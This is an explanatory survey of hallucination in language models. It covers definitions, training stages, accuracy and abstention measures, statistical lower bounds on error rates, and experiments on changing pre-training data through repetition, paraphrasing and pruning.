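# Reducing hallucination in language models: training for retrieval, reasoning and self-correction compared with changes to pre-training

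## What is hallucination, and at which stages of training can it be reduced?

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Their writing is nearly always fluent, but some of it is false. Researchers call a plausible falsehood produced by a language model a hallucination, although it has little in common with human hallucinations.

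*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, on 11 May 2025. The model was asked for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Kalai, and told to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Each answer looks like a fact on its own, and only the disagreement among them shows that the model was guessing. Later models had the same fault. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes asking three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. All three gave a wrong expansion, and Claude added that PGGB was a fund trading on the New York Stock Exchange.

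### What counts as a hallucination

OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements by language models. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers on automatic summarisation then used it for anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. Once models could answer questions without a source document, the word came to cover false statements about the world as well.

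The two meanings can conflict. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in general question answering might not, because it is true. A definition broad enough for both is that a hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or that its sources do not support. This definition covers three rather different failures.

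A model can contradict its prompt, which includes the question, the instructions and any attached document. This is usually called intrinsic hallucination. Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is one, but DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and two other models did about as badly. In an example from *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a user asks for a summary of a note about "my friend Hill", and the model calls the friend Lucas. Even a true answer can be an intrinsic hallucination. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a text that dates Google's founding to 2001 and a model that answers 1998, which is correct but contradicts the text.

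A model can also contradict facts about the world, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the birthdays. This is commonly called extrinsic hallucination, but definitions vary. *HalluLens* (2025) defines it relative to the training data, so an answer that was right when the model learned it but is now outdated does not count, even though it is just as false for a user. This affects comparisons of remedies, because search can correct outdated knowledge, and a study that leaves out such errors will show less benefit from it. Statements that nobody can check also complicate comparisons, because Zhang and colleagues count them all as hallucinations, while Liu and colleagues would mark them "unknown".

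The third failure is citing a source that does not support the claim. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model writes that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The reference is real and its details are correct, but according to the cited paper, the answers should not change over time. Checking only that the paper exists would miss this error, so Fan and colleagues also check whether its content supports the claim (known as grounding). They count a claim as a hallucination if either check fails.

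Liu and colleagues fit all three into one scheme. An evaluator splits the answer into separate claims, names the reference for judging them (a document, a database, or the real world), and sets which source takes priority when sources conflict. The evaluator then labels each claim true, false or unknown, and the answer contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. The priority rule becomes important once a model can search. In one of their examples, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia and places the country above New York, but according to a retrieved page, Freedonia comes from a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. If the retrieved page takes priority, a model that names a capital has hallucinated, even if it was following the user's premise.

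*HalluWorld* (2026) points out that misreading a fact, misremembering an earlier decision and trusting misinformation are all called hallucination but need different remedies. A search engine may well supply a birthday the model doesn't know, but it does little for a model that cannot count the letters in a word it has just received.

### How developers make a model, and how people use it

A new model is a network of numbers, called parameters or weights, that start out random. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, developers run a huge body of text through the network. At each point the network predicts the next word, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. As OpenAI explains, none of this text is labeled as true or false. The network learns to approximate fluent language from examples. According to *Pre-training LLM without Learning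 Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), recent production models train on hundreds to thousands of words or word fragments per parameter. At a thousand per parameter, a fairly small model with 8 billion parameters would need 8 trillion.

Pre-training produces a base model, which recalls facts from its weights. Researchers call this store parametric knowledge. A base model does not yet behave like an assistant. University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) compares how two versions of one model respond to a message from someone who feels overwhelmed at work and wants advice. The base version continues the text, since that is all its training has prepared it for, while the further-trained version treats the message as a question from a person.

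That further training is called post-training, and it usually combines several methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from worked examples of good answers. In preference training, it learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training adjusts it towards those that earn a higher reward. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model, describes assistants trained with these methods in that order, after three stages of base training: pre-training proper, a shorter "midtraining" and an extension that lets the model handle long documents.

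Other developers order the stages differently. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares six base models with their post-trained versions, reports that the developers of Apertus 1.5 put reinforcement learning before preference training, and that one variant of Olmo 3 applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no worked examples. Olmo 3's developers also released several assistants built on the same base model, so researchers can hold pre-training fixed and see what post-training alone changes. Varying pre-training while holding the later stages fixed would mean repeating pre-training, the largest stage.

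Once people start using a model, its weights normally stay fixed. Without search, it has only its parametric knowledge and the prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches outside documents and adds them to the model's input. The software may do this for every question, or the model may issue the queries itself. Either way, the model still has to read the documents correctly.

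Remedies for hallucination can act at any of these points:

| Stage | What changes | Remedies that act there |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The weights, from a random start | Cleaner or broader text; a different training objective; a different architecture |
| Mid-training | The weights of a nearly finished base model | A smaller, carefully chosen body of text |
| Post-training | The weights of a finished base model | Training to search, to reason before answering, to revise an answer or to decline one |
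| Use | The input and output, with the weights fixed | Retrieved documents; instructions in the prompt; outside fact-checking |

A model searches, reasons, revises or declines while it answers, though it may learn these behaviours in training. Self-correction means that the model revises its own answer. Abstention means that it declines to answer, or leaves out a claim, because its confidence is too low.

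### Prevention and mitigation

In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) survey the causes of hallucination and its remedies across a model's life. They divide the remedies into prevention and mitigation. Prevention takes place before or during the building of the foundational model and aims to make hallucinations less likely to arise. Mitigation comes after core pre-training and aims to reduce, correct or contain them. Under this division, filtering errors out of the training text is prevention, while RAG and fact-checking a finished answer are mitigation.

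The survey's own classification shows how hard it is to separate prevention from mitigation. Lamba and colleagues concede that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human judgements supply the reward, has features of both, and they place it under mitigation because of its main role. They list fine-tuning on reliable data under prevention, even though it takes place after pre-training, but they list a very similar practice, fine-tuning on fact-checked data and corrected outputs, under mitigation. They also count prompt engineering as prevention, though it changes only the instructions a finished model receives, along with a method that retrieves evidence while the model is answering, which they describe as closely allied to RAG. Although they define the two categories by when a remedy is applied, their lists seem to be based partly on whether it acts before or after a false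 sentence appears, which is a reasonable but different distinction.

For a comparison of training methods, it is more useful to classify changes by whether they were made while building the base model or afterwards. Papers use different terms for these changes. Zhang and colleagues use "mitigation" for remedies at every stage, including pre-training. In that wider sense, "pre-training mitigation" means a change to the data, objective or architecture of pre-training, which is roughly what Lamba and colleagues call prevention.

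Some methods, such as mid-training, straddle the line however it is defined. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* places mid-training between pre-training and post-training in the amount of computation it needs, and developers use it for purposes as different as adding a subject area and lengthening the input a model can handle. Pre-training a model to consult an outside store of text is another example, because it is both a change to pre-training and training for retrieval.

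### Measures

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the usual procedure for grading responses to questions with one right answer, in which a second language model compares each response with the known answer and grades it "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right, the error rate is the share it gets wrong, and the abstention rate is the share it declines to answer. The three add up to 100%, so accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the remaining responses are errors and how many are abstentions.

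Suppose two models are asked the same ten questions, and each answers four correctly. Model A guesses at the other six and gets them all wrong. Model B guesses at one, gets it wrong, and declines to answer the other five.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Error rate | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 6 | 0 | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 40% | 10% | 20% |

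A and B have the same accuracy, but A gave six false answers and B gave one. The last column matters to a user deciding how far to trust an answer they have received, since one in five of B's answers is still wrong.

Real models come close to this pattern. In OpenAI's published figures for SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined about half. When Kalai and colleagues tested a similar pair of models for their 2026 paper, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined 63.2%. They then repeated the test with a one-line instruction that gave no credit for abstaining. GPT-5-mini's abstention rate fell to 1.5%, while its accuracy rose by about 6 points and its error rate by about 56. Comparing models' error rates therefore means little unless they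 were given the same instructions.

Longer responses need a different measure, since a single paragraph may mix true and false claims. Fan and colleagues have a language model extract the claims from a response, look up the source for each and check the two against each other. Their hallucination rate is

H = (claims that fail the check) ÷ (claims extracted that a checker can verify).

This count includes only claims with a citation. The checking is also imperfect. On a sample of just over 120 claims, the automatic judge agreed with human annotators about a source's content 87.9% of the time, while the two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The share of claims that are hallucinated is also usually lower than the share of responses that contain a hallucination. If ten responses make ten claims each, and every response contains one falsehood, then 10% of the claims are hallucinations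 but 100% of the responses contain one. A reported figure such as "40% fewer hallucinations" could refer to either measure.

A developer who wants a model to make fewer false statements can change its pre-training, or can accept the gaps in the base model's knowledge and train it to search, reason, check its work and say when it doesn't know. How far can the second approach replace the first, and for which kinds of false statements?

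## Why does pre-training produce false statements even from true text?

Some hallucinations copy mistakes in the training text, but a model pre-trained in the usual way would produce falsehoods even if the text contained no mistakes. Kalai and colleagues proved this in their 2025 paper for models that imitate their training text well, and for some kinds of fact they calculated a minimum rate of falsehoods. Their proof holds even if the text includes many people saying "I don't know".

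### The "Is it valid?" problem

The proof compares generating a true statement with judging whether a given statement is true. Kalai and colleagues call the judging task "Is-It-Valid". Half of its examples are true statements, drawn from the training text at their usual frequency, and the other half are errors, drawn evenly from all plausible false statements. Each example is labelled as true or false, which should make judging easier than pre-training, where the model gets no labelled errors.

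Any language model can double as a judge. It assigns a probability to every possible text, so one can pick a threshold, label everything above it valid and label everything else an error. Kalai and colleagues put the threshold at 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements, and proved that for any model

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- err is the model's error rate, meaning the probability that a statement it generates is false.
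- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid examples that the threshold labels wrongly.
- |V| is the number of valid statements. The ratio |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. One person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
- δ (delta) is a measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the total that the training text gives to those same statements.

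The model generates a false statement above the threshold with a probability of more than 1/|E|, over twice the 1/(2|E|) that the statement adds to the judging error. Now suppose that true statements below the threshold make up 30% of the training text. If δ is near zero, the model also gives statements below the threshold a total probability of about 30%. Each of these statements has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the true ones have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the 30% goes to false statements.

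A model that has learned nothing about someone's birthday might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the Is-It-Valid examples, so err_iiv is 1/2, and δ is 0 because nothing lies above the threshold. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.73%.

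A model that always outputs "I don't know" never errs, and the bound allows for this through δ. Suppose the training text gives the birthday 80% of the time and says that it is unknown the other 20%. The abstaining model puts all of its probability on "I don't know", where the text puts 20%, so δ is 0.8. Since 2·err_iiv is also 0.8, the two cancel and the minimum error rate disappears. It disappears in the same way for a model that only recites its training examples. The argument therefore depends on whether pre-training keeps δ small.

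### Why the training loss keeps δ small

Pre-training minimises cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, where p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to text x. The loss is high when the model gives low probability to text that occurs. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying every probability above the threshold by a factor s, then rescaling all the probabilities so that they total 1 again. They show that the slope of the loss at s = 1 has exactly the size of δ. If the model puts 60% of its probability above the threshold and the text puts only 50% there, δ is 0.1, and shrinking those probabilities slightly would lower the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. The argument needs a model flexible enough to approximate this rescaling, which seems a safe assumption for a large network.

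This is a very weak kind of calibration, because a model that gives every string the same probability has δ = 0 without having learned any language. It also differs from ordinary calibration, which is agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that declines to answer exactly when it is unsure would be well calibrated in the ordinary sense but could still have a large δ, because its refusals would not match those in the training text.

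Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 as evidence that base models are calibrated in practice. The model's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Each question had only four answers, so this is indirect evidence about open-ended writing.

### Facts that appear only once

The bound implies a high error rate only where err_iiv is large, which happens when no pattern separates true statements from false ones. Kalai and colleagues model this case as "arbitrary facts". Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of every other answer, and the training text either gives that answer or abstains. Birthdays are close to this, since knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict another person's. In the supplement to their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues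 point out that the training data contain no information about the answers to unseen questions, so those answers can be treated as if they were drawn after training, and no judge can beat chance on them on average.

A method devised by Alan Turing and published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1953 can estimate how often unseen questions will come up. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species caught only once. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 20%. The share of the sample that appears exactly once estimates the total probability of everything not yet seen, which is called the missing mass.

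*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) connected this estimate to hallucination. One of its examples is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. A good predictor of text should give some probability to sentences like this, but nearly all of them would be false if a model made them up. If half of these posts appear exactly once in the training data, about half of the lunch reports a calibrated model generates are likely to be false.

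The 2025 paper extends the result to models that answer questions and can abstain. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, and min|E_c| is the smallest such number for any question. The term with N in it is a margin for luck in which examples ended up in the training data, and ln is the natural logarithm. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and δ = 0, the minimum error rate depends on N as follows:

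| Training examples (N) | Singleton rate | Minus 2/364 | Minus margin for luck | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 0.5% | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 20% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 20% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 19.3% |

Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. This is a fair approximation for very large data sets, but at a million examples the formula guarantees only about 8%, and below roughly 300,000 it guarantees nothing. The guarantee weakens because the proof needs a wider margin for smaller data sets, not because models trained on less text are more truthful. The new formula is still a big improvement for birthdays. Kalai and Vempala's formula, at the same 99% confidence, subtracts 300 times the ratio of true to false statements. For birthdays that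 is 300/364, or 82%, so the formula gives no minimum. It works well for lunches, where the false combinations vastly outnumber the true ones.

The singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of people. If the data mention one celebrity's birthday 91 times and nine other people's birthdays once each, nine of the ten birthdays are singletons, but the singleton rate is 9/100. The error rate likewise gives more weight to questions that come up more often.

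Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate is almost equal to the singleton rate, so the minimum error rate cannot be much higher. The learner memorises every answer in its training data. On an unseen question, it abstains at the rate found in the text for that question, and otherwise picks an answer at random. This helps to explain why adding "I don't know" to the corpus does not cure hallucination. People write "I don't know" about what they don't know, and a calibrated model copies how often they do so, which has little to do with what is missing from its own training data.

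More text may not solve the problem either. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the data set grows. Repetition does help. Nearly every country's capital appears many times in the training text, and models rarely get capitals wrong. Kalai and colleagues report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted link between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

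### Errors on facts that are not rare

The singleton explanation does not account for the references to books and articles that models are notorious for inventing. Publications tend to appear in many places, such as authors' web pages, CVs and other papers' bibliographies, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same training text would. Kalai and Vempala had already concluded that it can make sense for a model to consult a database of facts while it writes, even if the database contains only facts from the training data.

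Some models cannot represent the task. Trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the previous two. The sentences "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so a trigram model makes the same predictions for both, even though one should continue with "her mind" and the other with "his mind". It must therefore be wrong at least half the time on this pair, however much text it trains on.

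A modern example is DeepSeek-V3 miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, so the model receives this word as something like D/EEP/SEE/K rather than as eight letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, spells the word out letter by letter and counts correctly. Assuming the two models had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues infer that DeepSeek-V3 was a poor model for the task. If they are right, fixing this error did not require cleaner text or more of it.

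The 2025 paper lists three more causes:

- False training text. Real corpora contain errors, conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, and base models reproduce some of them. Cleaning the text attacks this cause directly, and post-training also reduces it.
- Unfamiliar prompts. A question that differs from anything in the training text can draw a wrong answer even when the facts are simple. The paper's example is whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier.
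- Computational hardness. The question can determine the answer completely and still leave no feasible way to find it, as when a user asks a model to decrypt a securely encrypted message. Abstaining is the only reliable way to avoid error here.

The minimum error rate for birthdays is no reason to think that a model must also contradict a document it is given. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that such contradictions must occur, because one can check the output against the document and discard whatever conflicts with it.

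### Is it a mistake to expect truth from a text predictor?

In a Substack post, Russ Abbott objects that Kalai and colleagues confuse generating fluent language with generating valid statements. He argues that pre-training does not label text as true or false, so nobody should expect the resulting model to tell true statements from false ones. He compares a language model to a 3D printer that makes exquisite objects but cannot judge whether they are fit for use. On this view, the theorems explain an unsurprising result, and penalising confident errors conflicts with the models' purpose.

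Abbott is right that the training objective rewards resemblance to text rather than truth, but the theorems don't assume otherwise. They give the rate at which a model that imitates true text will produce false statements, and that rate differs greatly between capitals and birthdays. The lack of true-or-false labels would not alone predict this difference, since neither kind of fact is labelled. His objection to penalties is weaker still, because post-training has a different objective, and developers can choose to reward truth or abstention.

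### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no training method could remove hallucination. They define hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a "ground truth" function that gives the correct output for every input. Both the model and the function are computable, meaning a program could calculate them. Using results from learning theory, they show that language models cannot learn every computable function, so a model used as a general problem solver must sometimes be wrong.

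Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A system could answer questions from a database, do arithmetic with a calculator, and output "I don't know" to everything else. It could give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it would never hallucinate. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. In a talk on this work, Santosh Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. Kalai and colleagues attribute its persistence in practice largely to tests that reward guessing.

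The counterexample refutes the general claim, but the conclusion "only for base models" is imprecise. The bound holds for any model at any stage, and its effect depends on the size of δ. A post-trained model that still matched the frequencies in its training text would have the same minimum error rate. A model pre-trained with an objective that did not push towards calibration could in principle avoid it. Current pre-training has this problem because it uses cross-entropy loss, which does push towards calibration.

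The database with a calculator is also a very limited assistant. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out that abstaining on every input trivially prevents hallucination, so the paper asks how large a class of questions a hallucination-free system can be guaranteed to answer correctly. That seems a better question than whether zero hallucination is possible. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the inevitability proofs as mathematics but questions their practical importance, since the inputs on which a model must fail could be so rare that users would hardly ever meet one.

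Removing calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use Kalai and Vempala's framework and define a model's innovation rate as the probability it assigns to statements absent from its training data. They prove that a model with a nonzero innovation rate almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. If at most one in every million unseen statements is true, then with 99% probability at least 99.99% of the model's new statements are false. A model can therefore avoid hallucinating only if it moves probability from unsupported claims to abstention or to statements it has seen.

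This result is less drastic than it sounds, because the framework assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which leaves no room for inference. A model trained on text saying that Lyon is in France and that France is in Europe has good grounds for placing Lyon in Europe, even if that statement never appears in the training data. Kalai and Vempala exclude such cases from their theory, and say that there is no statistical reason to err on systematic facts such as 572 < 120523. Das and Srivastava also tested their result on simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and found that innovation and hallucination rates rose together. But the judges only decided whether each generated text could be a review, so the test measured whether the text was well formed more than whether it was true.

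### Truth and breadth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) studies the same trade-off without probabilities. An opponent secretly picks a "language", meaning a set of strings, from an infinite list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time. The algorithm must eventually produce only strings that belong to the language and haven't yet been revealed. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that this is always possible, but their algorithm works by producing an ever narrower range of strings. If the language were the even numbers, an algorithm that produced only 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on would never be wrong, but it would leave out almost all even numbers.

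Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) showed in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that, for a large class of languages, a model that learns only from valid examples cannot both avoid invalid output and cover the whole language. It either hallucinates or suffers mode collapse, leaving out some valid output. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) found this conflict to be inherent under every formal definition of breadth, or coverage, in the earlier work.

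Those definitions are demanding, and a model could be very useful without full coverage. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, therefore treat breadth as a matter of degree and measure how densely a model's output fills the language. For example, the multiples of four cover half of the even numbers, while the powers of two cover a share that shrinks toward zero. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) continues the research on how much breadth a model can keep. All of these results concern abstract sets of strings and what happens eventually, so they don't measure how often an actual chatbot makes errors.

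A corpus of true statements contains no negative examples, however large it is, but post-training can supply one each time a grader marks an answer wrong. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback with negative examples can reduce hallucination while limiting mode collapse. Das and Srivastava likewise expect that feedback on a model's output could reduce hallucination while still letting the model produce something new.

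## How far can better pre-training data and objectives reduce hallucination?

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a base model's minimum error rate is roughly the singleton rate minus δ, the measure of miscalibration. A developer could lower that minimum by changing how often facts appear in the training text, or by changing the objective so that the model no longer copies the text's frequencies. Researchers have tried both, and have also tried to make models retain more of their training text. Some of these methods add knowledge, so users get more right answers, while others only reduce guessing, so the model refuses more often or keeps to subjects it has learned well.

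### Repeating some of the facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, first tested the theory on bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence from the item before it. They used film records from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They copied each record a random number of times and drew 10,000 training examples from the copies. They varied the singleton rate by changing how unevenly they copied the records. They counted any record generated by the trained models as a hallucination if it was not a true record. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

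They then fine-tuned four older language models, each with at most about 800 million parameters, on invented biographies that gave each person's birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. Models trained on sets with fewer singletons again hallucinated less. However, every training set contained 10,000 biographies in total, so a set with fewer singletons also described fewer different people. Lowering the singleton rate this way would narrow what a model could learn.

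In the more surprising experiment, Miao and Kearns kept the original training set, which had a singleton rate of 27.65%. They trained T5-Small, the smallest of the four models, normally for two-thirds of the run, then repeated a random 5% of the biographies ten times each for the rest. The model became more miscalibrated, and its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%.

Deliberately miscalibrating a model can reduce hallucination. Suppose a calibrated model gives 70% of its probability to statements it has learned well and 30% to statements it cannot tell apart from plausible falsehoods, nearly all of which are false. If repetition moves 12 points of probability from the uncertain statements to the well-learned ones, the hallucination rate falls from about 30% to about 18%, a cut of 40%. The model has learned no new facts, but it is now miscalibrated because it produces well-learned statements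 82% of the time, while they make up only 70% of the training text. Miscalibration in the opposite direction would raise the hallucination rate, and in the bigram experiments without repetition, miscalibration and hallucination rose together.

This remedy works best when the model can choose its own subject. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in free writing, where a model can stick to people it knows well, but it can't do that when a user asks for a particular person's birthday. When they prompted T5-Small for specific facts, its error rate dipped slightly after the repetition began and then levelled off, whereas without repetition it would have kept falling slowly.

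The effect was also much weaker in GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Repetition late in training increased hallucination in both GPT-2 models, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8–10%. Repetition at both ends made little difference to any of the four models. Miao and Kearns estimate that reducing hallucination by up to 38% takes 1.5 times the normal amount of computation, and reducing it by up to 62% takes 2.5 times. They warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often, and that heavy repetition could interfere with learning general rules such as arithmetic. Their results cast doubt on the standard practice of removing all duplicates from training text, but they come from bigram models and fine-tuning, so they don't show what repetition would do in full-scale pre-training.

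### How a model acquires facts

Repetition also affects how quickly a model learns. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a 44-million-parameter model from scratch on invented biographies and tracked its knowledge during training. The model first learned general statistics, such as how common each university was. Its performance then stalled while the network formed the internal circuits that connect a name to the facts stored about it. The stall's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data, and the model began to learn who had studied where only after it ended.

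Once the model had started to learn about individuals, it also began to make confident, wrong predictions about people who were not in its training data. A well-calibrated model would have spread its probability over all the plausible birth dates, so the statistical argument does not make this overconfidence inevitable. The model was still less confident about these people than about those in its training data, so later training could teach a model to abstain when its confidence is low.

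Zucchet and colleagues also found that adding facts after pre-training is difficult. When they fine-tuned the model on new people, it lost much of its knowledge of the original ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing the old biographies back in only partly prevented this. Changing the order of the original training worked better, with the model starting on a small group of people and then moving on to the whole population. It got through the stall sooner and ended up knowing more.

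### Restating facts in different words

Zucchet and colleagues adapted their biographies from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2023), which found that models need to see facts in varied wording. A model that sees a fact only in one sentence may memorise the sentence without being able to use the fact elsewhere. If so, developers can get more from a limited supply of good text by rewriting it.

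Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has done this at frontier scale with Kimi K2, which was among the strongest open models when it appeared in 2025. The model has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes how the team used a language model to rewrite reference text in different styles and from different perspectives, then checked each passage against its source. They tested the method on an early version of Kimi K2. Ten passes over the original Wikipedia text gave an accuracy of 23.76% on SimpleQA. Ten passes over a single rewritten version gave 27.39%, and one pass over each of ten rewritten versions gave 28.94%. The gain is modest, and if the model attempted every question, it still got about 71% of them wrong. Most of the gain came with the first rewrite, and the team rewrote other large collections of text at most twice.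 They list keeping hallucinations out of the rewritten text as an unsolved problem.

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model devise its own ways to study each document beyond paraphrasing it, such as putting events on a timeline, writing quiz questions or linking a new fact to related ones. The model then applied each method to the document, and they trained it on the results. They compared this with simpler approaches on Llama 3.1 8B, a base model with 8 billion parameters, generating about 4 billion words of training text for each approach. They tested the models on the SimpleQA questions that Wikipedia can answer and on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings. For both tests, the models studied the documents that contained the answers.

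| Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy on SimpleQA subset | Accuracy on FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Repeating the documents | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrasing them | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Generating questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% | 26.8% |
| No extra training, but the right document in the prompt | 65.9% | 44.4% |

Active Reading added a lot of knowledge to the model. It did better than training on generated questions and answers, even though those covered slightly more of the test answers. Lin and colleagues think this is because the Active Reading documents were more varied and repeated one another much less. On the Wikipedia questions, the trained model did nearly as well from memory as the original model did when given the right document. On FinanceBench, where many questions also require reasoning, having the document was still far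 better.

These were favourable conditions, because the test documents made up only about 0.1% of Wikipedia. Performance fell sharply when Lin and colleagues added even 16 times as many documents. To recover it, they had to raise the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights, and mix in a large amount of ordinary pre-training text. Partial learning led one of the weaker versions of the model to produce the kind of plausible falsehood that the method was meant to prevent. Asked who won the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, it named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in a different year.

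For the full-scale version, Lin and colleagues turned 6 million Wikipedia articles into a trillion tokens of study material. They trained the 8B model on this and an equal amount of ordinary text four times over. Its accuracy on the full SimpleQA test of obscure facts rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, compared with 17.1% for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters and 24.9% for DeepSeek-V3. The model was still wrong on more than three-quarters of the questions if it attempted them all. Gains on two easier tests, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, were only 2 to 4 points. The training took 8 trillion tokens, comparable to a whole pre-training run for a model of this size, and produced a model specialised in Wikipedia.

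### Removing text

*Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) shows that when the facts in the training data contain more information than a model can hold, the model memorises fewer of them than it has room for. The loss is worse when some facts appear much more often than others. Ye, Feldman and Talwar therefore use the training loss to select examples, limiting the number of facts and making their frequencies more even. When they pre-trained a 110-million-parameter model from scratch on Wikipedia text, this selection let it memorise 1.3 times as many facts as training on the full text did, matching a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the full text.

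Pruning increases what a model knows overall by leaving out some facts, and the model must still guess or abstain when asked about them. A developer could avoid this loss by keeping rare facts in an external store and pre-training the model to look them up.

Ye and colleagues count how many facts a model can recall, while the 40% reduction concerns how often a model writes something false when it can choose its subject. Evening out the frequencies therefore does not necessarily contradict the advice of Miao and Kearns, who made them less even. Zucchet and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the best balance changes during training. Uneven frequencies shortened the initial stall but then slowed the learning of facts about people who appeared rarely.

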